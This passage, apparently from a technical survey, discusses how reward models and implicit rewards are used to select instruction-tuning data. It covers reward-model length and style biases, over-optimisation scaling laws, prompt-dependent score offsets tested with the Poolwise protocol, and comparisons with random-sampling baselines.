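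The other use is to score the reference answers of a whole pool and keep the highest-scoring samples. This also decides which instructions remain, whereas rejection sampling usually keeps them all and improves the answers. Ranking a pool also requires scores that are comparable across instructions. Reward models are trained to compare answers to the same instruction, and rejection sampling makes the same kind of comparison, so any constant added to the scores for that instruction cancels. Ranking a pool might compare a translation with a cover letter, and the training pairs don't determine how those two scores should relate.

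### Early evidence that reward goes with quality

In *Instruction Mining*, Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested whether measurements that take little compute can predict the quality of a training set. They mixed four datasets in random proportions to make 129 sets of 1,000 samples and trained Llama 2 7B on each. They then measured each model's loss on GPT-4's answers to 80 instructions and used regression to predict that loss from nine indicators, including length, perplexity and the average score from a small reward model.

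The best-fitting rule kept the reward score and another model's ratings of naturalness, coherence and understandability, but dropped perplexity. A reward score one point higher was associated with a loss about 0.8% lower. The rule also associated more understandable answers with worse data, which suggests that the indicators overlap and that individual coefficients are not very informative.

A better test is to use the rule on new data. Cao and colleagues applied it to 100,000 OpenOrca samples, half with answers from GPT-4 and half from GPT-3.5. They then removed one indicator at a time, refitted the rule and selected samples again. The table shows losses against GPT-4's answers on two sets of instructions, so lower is better.

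| 1,000 samples from OpenOrca | Self-Instruct | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 0.958 | 0.711 |
| Rule without reward score | 0.988 | 0.762 |
| Rule without understandability | 0.989 | 0.746 |
| Random | 1.001 | 0.746 |
| Random, from GPT-4's answers only | 0.955 | 0.712 |

Cao and colleagues call the reward score the most important indicator. That holds on MT-Bench, but on Self-Instruct removing understandability does just as much harm as removing the reward score. In a separate experiment of theirs, shown in the last row, a random draw from GPT-4's half of the pool does as well as the full rule, so the rule may mainly have picked out the answers that GPT-4 wrote. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, training on 10,000 selected samples gave an average of 58.7%, the same as training on 10,000 random ones.

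### Using the reward model twice

Du, Zong and Zhang (2023), in *MoDS*, use a reward model both to find good reference answers and to find instructions that the model handles badly:

1. Score every sample in the pool and keep those above a threshold.
2. Choose a small, varied seed set from these with a k-center method.
3. Train the model on the seed set and let it answer all the instructions that passed step 1.
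4. Score these answers with the same reward model and keep the instructions whose answers fall below a second threshold.
5. Choose a varied subset of these, add it to the seed set, and train the original model on both.

The reward model gave a score of 6.44 to a clear definition of economics and −3.09 to the answer "11" for 2³ + 3². The correct answer is 17, so the low score is appropriate, but a correct answer given as a bare number might also have scored low. For Alpaca, both thresholds were 0. Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the zero point, so that cut-off has no meaning beyond this reward model.

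For a larger pool of 214,526 samples, Du and colleagues set the thresholds at 1 and −1. Every sample added in step 5 therefore has a gap score above 2 and a reference answer that is good by the reward model's standard. Selecting by gap score alone would also allow a reference answer that scores −3 if the model's own answer scores −6.

GPT-4 compared Llama 2 7B models, each trained on one selection from Alpaca, with a model trained on all 52,002 samples. The counts below are totals across the five test sets, which together contain 1,030 instructions.

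| Selection from Alpaca | Samples | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | about 2,600 | 618 | 238 | 174 |
| MoDS | 1,000 | 589 | 255 | 186 |
| MoDS | 2,000 | 644 | 235 | 151 |

With the larger pool, training on 4,000 samples selected by MoDS worked better than training on the full set. It also worked better than training on 4,000 samples chosen only for variety from those that passed the first quality filter, which is good evidence that looking for instructions the model answers poorly helps. But Du and colleagues never compared MoDS with a random draw from the unfiltered pool, so the experiment doesn't show what that filter contributed.

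Later tests of the same reward model, a DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant, give a reason to doubt that filter. In *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), the model did no better than chance at telling right from wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems, and its scores across a broad benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with answer length. MoDS may therefore have selected long answers, which the GPT-4 judge may also have preferred.

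### Reading a reward off likelihoods

A developer can also compute a reward from two language models without training a reward model. Suppose we train a base model to earn a high reward *r* while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here *D*_KL, the KL divergence, measures how far the trained model's answers have shifted from the base model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

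$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to an instruction, so it cancels when we compare two answers. The rest is the implicit reward, which is high if training made the answer more probable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this result to train a language model directly on preference pairs.

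In the earlier example, the base model gave "Six cookies each." a probability of 0.04 and "Seven cookies each." a probability of 0.002. If training changes these to 0.32 and 0.001, the implicit rewards with β = 1 are ln 8 = 2.08 and ln 0.5 = −0.69. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 94% probability that the right answer is preferred to the wrong one.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DavIR*, use this idea to select instruction data. They train the base model on the whole pool and compute how much this lowers the loss on each sample, as a share of the original loss:

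$$S(x,y) = \frac{\ell_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) - \ell_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\ell_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

DavIR scores each sample by how much training lowers the model's loss on it, as a fraction of the loss before training. For "Six cookies each.", the loss falls from 3.22 to 1.14, so the score is 0.65. DavIR then trains the base model again on only the highest-scoring samples. IFD also uses a ratio of losses, but DavIR compares the losses before and after training.

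The division matters because the plain difference in loss depends heavily on length. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Alpaca, dividing reduced the rank correlation with length from 0.75 to 0.30. On a set of programming problems, however, it raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.62.

This score does not use human preferences. The tuned model has learned to imitate the pool, so the implicit reward is high for text that it learned well, and a bad answer that it memorised would also score well. Zhou and colleagues describe the score as "learnability", which is more accurate than "quality".

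The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for Gemma 2B. Training on all of Alpaca gives 18.3%.

| Samples | Random | Highest loss difference | DavIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| 6,000 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 20.2 |
| 10,000 | 17.6 | 16.7 | 19.7 |

Zhou and colleagues state that 6% of Alpaca, selected by DavIR, is enough to beat the full dataset with both LLaMA and Gemma models. In this test, however, Gemma needed about twice that much data to beat the full dataset. At 6%, or about 3,000 samples, DavIR only matched random selection. A win rate near 20% on 805 instructions has a standard error of 1.4 points, so DavIR's lead over full training may be due to chance. Its lead over random selection is more convincing, at three to four points for each size from 6,000 to 9,000 samples.

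DavIR gave no clear gain on GSM8K's training problems, where accuracy rose almost in proportion to the number of samples, regardless of which ones were used. It also can't save compute on a first run, because it has to train a model on the whole pool before it can score any samples.

DavIR's results bear on whether each model needs its own data. Zhou and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to select 8,000 samples, then trained that model on them. It scored 1.125 against the same model trained on the full dataset, where 1 means a tie. When the 13-billion-parameter model selected the samples, the smaller model scored 0.825. This contrasts with the close agreement between GPT-2 and Llama 2 on IFD, perhaps because DavIR measures what one particular model gained from training.

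### Length, format and other biases

Yu and colleagues' loop used FsfairX as its reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) measured how often FsfairX picks the better of two answers on RewardBench, an older benchmark, and split the answer pairs by surface features.

| Feature | Better answer has more | Better answer has less |
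|---|---|---|
| Length | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| Paragraphs | 93.2% | 75.6% |
| Exclamation marks | 90.8% | 71.1% |

Some of the difference may arise because pairs with a shorter winner are harder. RM-Bench gives cleaner evidence because it varies style deliberately. FsfairX chose the better answer 88.4% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, but only 49.8% of the time, about chance, when the worse answer did. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored only 52.4% on these harder pairs.

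In one example, FsfairX scored two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. It gave −3.031 to a long answer with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone", and −3.047 to a short, correct one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a 50.4% preference for the wrong answer. The gap is tiny, but a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring answer would select the wrong one.

Newer reward models can penalise length too heavily. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models a wrong solution to a maths problem and a right one, which was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. The DeBERTa model favoured padding, but several recent models penalised it so much that they more often preferred the wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

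The same tests found biases that matter for instruction data:

- When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, so selection could teach a model to sound certain.
- When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they could identify the right answer without the suggestion.
- Scores also varied with how typical a text was of a particular language model. The correlations were weak, around 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models, but many pools mix answers from several models.

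Removing one bias can strengthen another. A simple length penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench from 86.7% to 89.7%. A stronger statistical correction raised its accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs to 80.1%, but lowered it on the easy pairs to 59.6%. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, using a reward with a length penalty. The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published bias corrections, none of which came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

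### Unfamiliar text and misleading benchmarks

A reward model is also less reliable on text that differs from its preference training data. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 model by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model than the Tülu 3 model, or was trained on instructions from a different source than those used in the reinforcement learning.

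Benchmark scores alone are not enough to choose a reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when the reward models were used to train other models. The Skywork team compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on seven newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so much of the apparent progress may have been variations on one model.

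RewardBench 2 does better for rejection sampling, where it is a reasonable guide to which reward model to use. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to each instruction, and the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The benchmark is less useful for judging how well a model ranks a pool of examples with different instructions, because it only compares answers to the same instruction.

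### When harder selection makes things worse

Selecting more strictly on a flawed score can eventually lower true quality, an effect called over-optimisation. Measuring it with people would take a huge number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used these to pick the best of *n* answers, and checked the picks with the large one. As *n* grew, the true score rose at first and then fell. It followed the formula

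$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and an ordinary draw, and α and β are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000.

The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.90 for the best of 16 answers, peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 147, and falls to 0.66 for the best of 60,000.

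It is unclear whether the formula also describes selection from a pool. If it does, keeping the top 5% corresponds to *d* = √(ln 20) ≈ 1.73, which is before the peak in this example, and keeping the top 1% corresponds to *d* ≈ 2.15, just past the peak.

The fall requires systematic errors among the highest scores. If the score were just true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, stricter selection would improve quality less than expected but never lower it. Systematic errors could arise if longer answers are better up to a point, but the very highest scores go to rambling ones.

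More preference data postpones the problem, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 300,000 to 3 million would increase it by only about 9%.

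Over-optimisation also occurs with implicit rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and similar methods, and correcting for length did not remove it.

### Why the reward model may have won the three-way comparison

The reward model ranked first in Yu and colleagues' loop, but its lead over GPT-4 was within the sampling error and may not be real. The following explanations assume that it was real, and they are conjecture because the experiment tested none of them.

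The most plausible explanation for the reward model's advantage over GPT-4 is that the gap score suits a reward model unusually well, because it compares two answers to the same instruction, as Bradley-Terry training does. GPT-4 rated each answer separately, so tied ratings may have hidden small differences. Showing GPT-4 both answers side by side would test this explanation. The advantage over perplexity is easier to understand, because the perplexity gap favors garbled references.

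The loop's selection may also have been too weak to cause over-optimisation. It only shifted weight between clusters, twice, based on average scores, and never picked the highest-scoring samples, so a few absurdly high scores could do little harm.

Alternatively, the gain may have come from FsfairX's bias toward length and structure. The loop would then have favoured samples with long, orderly answers and explicit working, which could plausibly improve GSM8K scores even if the reward model's scores didn't reflect whether the working was right. Repeating the loop with a length penalty on the reward would show how much of the gain remains.

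## Comparing scores across different prompts

Standard reward-model training only compares answers to the same instruction, so a reward model can rank the answers to every instruction correctly and still be useless for choosing between instructions. In a pool like WizardLM, each instruction has a single reference answer, so a filter can only choose between instructions.

### The free offset

Research on reward models usually calls the instruction a prompt. Take any reward *r*(*x*, *y*) and add a number *c*(*x*) that depends only on the prompt:

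$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

For two answers to the same prompt, the added number cancels:

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference, so *r* and *r*′ have the same training loss. They also give the same ranking of answers to each prompt, the same best answer out of *n*, and the same accuracy on a benchmark that compares answers to one prompt. Adding more preference pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because the offset cancels in each one. But when a filter compares answers to two different prompts, replacing *r* with *r*′ changes the difference between their scores by *c*(*x*₁) − *c*(*x*₂), which could be any number.

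Suppose a pool holds two answers to Beth's problem and two to a request for a cover letter, and the budget is two.

| Answer | Original score | Letters raised by 2.5 | Cookies raised by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Six cookies each." | 1.3 (keep) | 1.3 | 3.8 (keep) |
| "Eight cookies each." | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1.8 (keep) |
| Strong letter | 0.9 (keep) | 3.4 (keep) | 0.9 |
| Vague letter | 0.2 | 2.7 (keep) | 0.2 |

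The score differences between answers to the same prompt are the same in all three columns, but the first filter keeps the best answer to each prompt, the second drops Beth's problem altogether, and the third keeps a wrong answer.

The offset can change which answers a top-*b* filter selects, but it is harmless in reinforcement learning, the main use of reward models. Lamparth and colleagues explain that it does not change the best possible model under a KL penalty, because it multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, which normalising removes. Doubling all the scores has the same effect on reinforcement learning as halving the penalty, but it does not change what a top-*b* filter selects. A reward model's success in reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that it can filter a pool.

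### Offsets in real reward models

In practice, a reward model's offset seems to vary systematically with the prompt. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had five language models each write 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts for chat, instruction following, maths and code, and scored the answers with a reward model. A linear model given only an embedding of the prompt could predict the average score on prompts it hadn't been trained on. For the OpenAssistant reward model that MoDS also used, it explained 46% to 59% of the variance, depending on which language model wrote the answers.

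A purely arbitrary offset would not be this predictable. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that training on many prompts with few answers each pushes a reward model towards a single scale. A predictable offset can still be wrong. If a reward model scored every letter-writing answer two points above every arithmetic answer, its averages would be easy to predict, but a filter based on its scores would keep mostly letters.

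### The Poolwise test

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski directly tested how well reward models select across prompts. Their protocol, Poolwise, pools answers to many prompts, keeps a fixed share with the highest scores, and averages the quality labels of those answers. They report accuracy within prompts separately.

The main test uses 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each prompt has four answers, which makes a pool of 1,512, and the test keeps 30% of them, or 454. A random selection averages 2.83, and the best possible selection averages 3.73. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters selected answers that averaged 3.20 to 3.33, which is 42% to 56% of the way from random to the best possible.

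Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then removed the offset. They had two small language models each write six new answers to every prompt, and scored these with the reward model too. For each prompt, they subtracted the average score of the twelve new answers from the score of each of the four original answers. Subtracting the same amount from all four can't change their order.

| Reward model | Trained on | Raw selection | Change after subtraction | Share replaced | Rating of answers added | Rating of answers removed |
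|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Tülu 3 | pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| ArmoRM | ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| URM | ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 |
| DPA | ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 |

All six selections got worse, and none of the 95% confidence intervals includes zero. Skywork-V2 lost three quarters of its lead over random selection, while DPA lost about a seventh. The models trained on ratings did slightly better with raw scores, as expected if ratings help fix the offset. But ArmoRM and DPA had trained on HelpSteer ratings, so this isn't a clean comparison.

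The loss arises because some prompts in HelpSteer do have better answers than others. About a quarter of the variance in the human ratings lies between prompts. Subtraction discards this information, so the filter takes fewer answers from the prompts with the best-rated answers and more from those with the worst. The number of answers a filter takes from each prompt matters far more here than how it ranks the answers within a prompt. If each reward model had kept its ranking within prompts but taken the ideal number of answers from each, it would have closed about 90% of the distance to the best possible selection.

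The loss appeared at every retention rate from 10% to 70%, and for five of the six models it was largest at 10%. This is a concern for instruction tuning, where selection often keeps less than 10% of the data.

Two closed LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave similar results. Using the average of ten ratings as each judge's score, they selected answers averaging 3.23 and 3.26, and subtraction lowered these averages by 0.10 and 0.22 points. On IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit, subtraction lowered the share of selected answers that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points. For half of the IFEval prompts, the six candidate answers either all passed or all failed, so only choosing between prompts could improve the pass rate in those cases. The results on news summaries were weaker. After subtraction, the summaries selected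 by five of the six reward models covered somewhat less of the key facts, while coverage with ArmoRM rose by a negligible amount.

### Raw scores are useful but biased

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting only part of the average, choosing the fraction using half of the prompts and testing it on the other half. The best fraction was almost always zero. More flexible corrections didn't clearly beat raw scores either.

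Raw scores still differ between prompts in ways that human ratings don't. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset, differences between prompts account for almost none of the variance in human ratings, but for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six reward models' scores. Most reward models and judges also scored answers to long prompts lower than answers to short ones, although the human ratings hardly differed. A filter based on these scores would tend to discard long instructions for no good reason.

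Fixed thresholds are also unreliable. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2. Anyone who reuses a published cut-off, such as the zero that MoDS applied to Alpaca, should first check how much of the new pool it keeps.

### Training on each prompt's average rating

If the offset is free under Bradley-Terry training, a different loss might fix it. Suppose a prompt has *n* answers with scores *r*ⱼ and human ratings *h*ⱼ, and let *e*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ − *h*ⱼ be the errors. The average squared error splits into two parts:

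$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2$$

The first part measures errors in the relative scores of answers to the same prompt. The second measures whether the prompt's average score matches its average rating, so it sets the offset.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a reward model. One used both parts, one used only the first, and one used both but with the average ratings shuffled among the prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of two sizes on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four answers each, repeated every run with five seeds, and tested the models on 1,123 other prompts. A random selection from these averages 2.85.

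| Model size | Average rating in the loss | Rating of the selected 30% | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7B | shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7B | none | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6B | correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6B | shuffled | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6B | none | 3.20 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the version without average ratings was the most accurate within prompts, but it selected worse data than the version with the correct averages. Choosing between these models by within-prompt accuracy would therefore lead to the wrong choice for filtering. Including the correct averages increased the lead over random selection by roughly 30%, with an improvement in every pair of runs that shared a seed. The version with shuffled averages also had a second term in its loss but didn't improve, which shows that the benefit comes from the information in the averages.

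In a separate experiment, a 1.7B model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs from HelpSteer2 selected HelpSteer answers with an average rating of 3.04, while a model trained on the ratings of the same answers selected answers averaging 3.22. The Bradley-Terry model still beat random selection by about 0.2, so its scores were useful across prompts.

### Other ways to fix the offset

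Training on ratings requires raters who share a standard. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead used the reactions of chatbot users. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages into levels, from rejecting the previous answer to being satisfied with it. The researchers then trained a reward model on the resulting 186,000 labelled answers to predict the level.

They then tested whether the scores were comparable across prompts, using 948 answers from conversations held out of training. Their model separated well-received answers from badly received ones better than several Bradley-Terry models did. But the test labels came from almost the same procedure as the training labels, which favours their model. In the Poolwise test, it selected answers rated 3.24, within the range of the other six, and lost 0.17 after subtraction. Its advantage may therefore not extend to other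 kinds of ratings.

Annotators could also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both answers in a pair to have the same prompt. If the prompts differ, the offsets no longer cancel, so the reward model has to learn how they relate. The paper also shows that, under certain assumptions about the distribution of scores, such pairs differ more in quality on average, which should make them easier to label. However, annotators would have to decide, for example, whether a correct sum is better than a decent cover letter, and they may not agree on what "better" means.

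### What the gap score discards

The gap score is the same kind of subtraction, but with only one comparison answer, written by the model being trained. It cancels the offset, so it suits a reward model trained on pairs, but it also cancels any real quality that the two answers share.

For example, three samples might have these quality scores on HelpSteer's scale:

| Sample | Reference answer | Model's answer | Gap |
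|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A filter on raw quality would select B and A. The gap ranks B and C equally, both above A. Yu and colleagues have a reason for ranking A last, since they treat the gap as a sign of what the model can still learn, and a model that already scores 3.3 has little to gain from A. But the gap doesn't distinguish B, which has an excellent answer, from C, which has a mediocre one.

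Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also ran their HelpSteer test with a single comparison answer per prompt, which is the closest parallel to the gap. The selected answers' average rating fell by 0.08 to 0.33 points, compared with 0.05 to 0.33 with twelve comparison answers in the same run. A single answer is a noisier baseline, but most of the drop remains with twelve, so it comes mainly from losing real differences between prompts.

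Subtraction can lower the average human rating of the selected answers even on HelpSteer2, where these ratings hardly differ between prompts. Each prompt has two answers, and the researchers subtracted the other answer's score from each answer's own. As intended, the share of selected answers that people had rated below the alternative fell from 21–27% to 10–18%. But the average rating of the selection didn't improve for any of the six models, and fell by up to 0.24. An answer can score far above the alternative because it is good or because the alternative is bad, as with B and C.

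The gap also depends on comparing answers to the same prompt, where an LLM judge's scores can be less accurate than they are overall. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the answer with the highest score gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. About three quarters of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, which a gap score would remove.

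Ties made up two thirds of the comparisons and caused much of the trouble. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%, although some deliberately easy pairs inflate these shares. Direct comparison might therefore have improved Yu and colleagues' GPT-4 loop too.

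### Limits of the parallel

Poolwise measures how people rated the selected answers, whereas the gap is supposed to find samples that improve a particular model. Lower-rated answers could still improve that model more if they covered its weaknesses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7B model on preference pairs chosen with raw scores and with centred scores (those with the prompt's average subtracted). The two training sets overlapped little, but both models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the starting model. Since neither selection produced a measurable improvement, the experiment can't show which was better. It also used DPO rather than instruction tuning.

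Yu and colleagues' loop also differs by averaging the gaps over clusters. This reduces the noise from individual answers, but it can't restore information that the subtraction removed. A cluster whose answers are all good can still have the same average gap as one whose answers are all poor.

Replacing the gaps with raw reward scores wouldn't necessarily be better. Hasanaliyev and colleagues could predict average scores from prompt embeddings, and k-means groups samples by their embeddings, so samples in the same cluster probably have similar offsets. Averaging wouldn't remove those offsets, and the loop would favour the kinds of request the reward model tends to score highly. Yu and colleagues compared clusters by their average reward-model scores when they analysed data quality, but they didn't use those averages as weights. Running the loop once with raw averages and once with gaps would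 show which matters more for training.

The two could also be used together, as in MoDS. In the example above, requiring a minimum score of 3 for the reference answer would remove C, and ranking by the gap would then put B ahead of A.

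## Random selection as the baseline

Random sampling often matches or beats selection by score. In Liu and colleagues' tests, for example, it did better than choosing the samples with the highest perplexity or the highest single ratings from ChatGPT. Because random sampling requires no scoring, a scoring method has to improve on it to be worth the extra compute.

### Why a random draw does well

A random draw keeps roughly the same mix of samples as the pool. If a group makes up a share *p* of the pool, a draw of *b* samples contains about *bp* of them, with a standard deviation of about √(*bp*(1 − *p*)). In a draw of 10,000, a group that makes up 2% of the pool supplies about 200 samples, give or take 14. A filter could take 2,000 samples from the same group, or none. Only tiny groups are at risk of being missed entirely in a random draw. A group that makes up 0.01% of the pool supplies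 one sample on average, and about 37% of draws miss it.

A random draw also adds no bias. If a tenth of the pool's answers are wrong, about a tenth of the drawn answers will be wrong too. Selecting with a good score would lower that share, but selecting with a score that ranks garbled answers highly makes the training set worse than the pool.

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested whether variety explains the strength of random selection. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions, choosing 1% to 75% of each set either at random or by one of five measures of difficulty, including perplexity. Random selection was consistently competitive and often performed best.

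They then sorted each set into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the full set, *P*, with its share of the selection, *Q*, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \log\frac{Q_j}{M_j}, \qquad M_j = \frac{P_j + Q_j}{2}$$

The divergence is zero when the shares match. Suppose three clusters hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the pool. A selection with shares of 10%, 20% and 70% has a divergence of 0.15, while a random draw with shares of 48%, 31% and 21% has a divergence of 0.0002. In the experiment, random selection always had the lowest average divergence, and the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90. However, these correlations appear to combine all the budgets. A larger selection resembles the pool more closely and also gives the model more to learn from, so part of the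 correlation may come from size.

### Uniform and balanced sampling

Uniform sampling gives every example in the pool the same chance of being selected, so it copies the pool's imbalances. Balanced sampling draws equally from each source dataset, and if one runs out, the others fill the rest of its quota.

The difference is large in the pool that *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds from the datasets behind Tülu 2. The pool has 5.8 million samples from 12 sources, but 71% of the samples come from Open Orca.

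| Source | Samples in pool | Uniform draw of 10,000 | Balanced draw of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Orca | 4,111,858 | 7,068 | 908 |
| ShareGPT | 100,054 | 172 | 908 |
| Code Alpaca | 20,022 | 34 | 908 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 2 | 908 |
| Hard-coded answers | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Balanced sampling depends on how people packaged the data into sources, so it is not neutral. FLAN counts as two of the 12 sources here, so it gets two shares. Balanced sampling also requires source labels, and without them a developer would have to sample from clusters instead.

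When Ivison and colleagues drew 326,000 samples from this pool, balancing raised the average of seven benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.5. On a pool built from the datasets behind Tülu 3, it made almost no difference (74.6 and 74.7). Many papers report only one kind of random baseline, and on an unbalanced pool a method could beat uniform sampling just by correcting the imbalance.

### Five random draws from a large pool

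Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, measured how much random selection varies. They used two large pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with about a million samples from 16 sources, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. From each pool they drew 10,000 samples at random five times and made six selections of the same size with published methods:

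- LESS looks for samples whose gradients (the changes they would make to the model's weights) resemble those of target examples.
- IFD keeps the samples with the highest instruction-following difficulty.
- SelectIT has the model being trained, or a relative of it, rate the samples.
- Cross-entropy keeps the samples with the highest total negative log-probability, which favours long answers.
- DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the samples furthest from those already chosen.
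- ZIP looks for a set that a file-compression program can't shrink much, a sign of little repetition.

The table shows averages over BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU and IFEval, with IFEval's strict and loose scores counted separately.

| Selection | OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | WildChat, Qwen2 7B | WildChat, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, lowest of five | 57.0 | 51.6 | 58.5 | 52.8 |
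| Random, average | 58.1 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| Random, highest of five | 59.3 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Whole pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

No method consistently beat random selection by more than a point, the margin that Xia and colleagues considered substantial. ZIP came closest. It led by 1.3 and 1.2 points on WildChat, but on OpenHermes it led by 0.7 points with one model and gained nothing with the other.

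If every method were equivalent to a random draw, each of the 24 results would have a one in six chance of beating all five random runs and the same chance of losing to all five, which would give about four wins and four losses. There are actually five wins and ten losses, so these methods do harm more often than they help.

The random runs' average scores differ by up to 2.4 points, and their scores on single benchmarks differ by more. Llama 3's GSM8K score after training on WildChat ranged from 52.6 to 60.3, depending on the random sample. A paper that compared its method with a single low-scoring sample could easily report a gain of several points on such a test.

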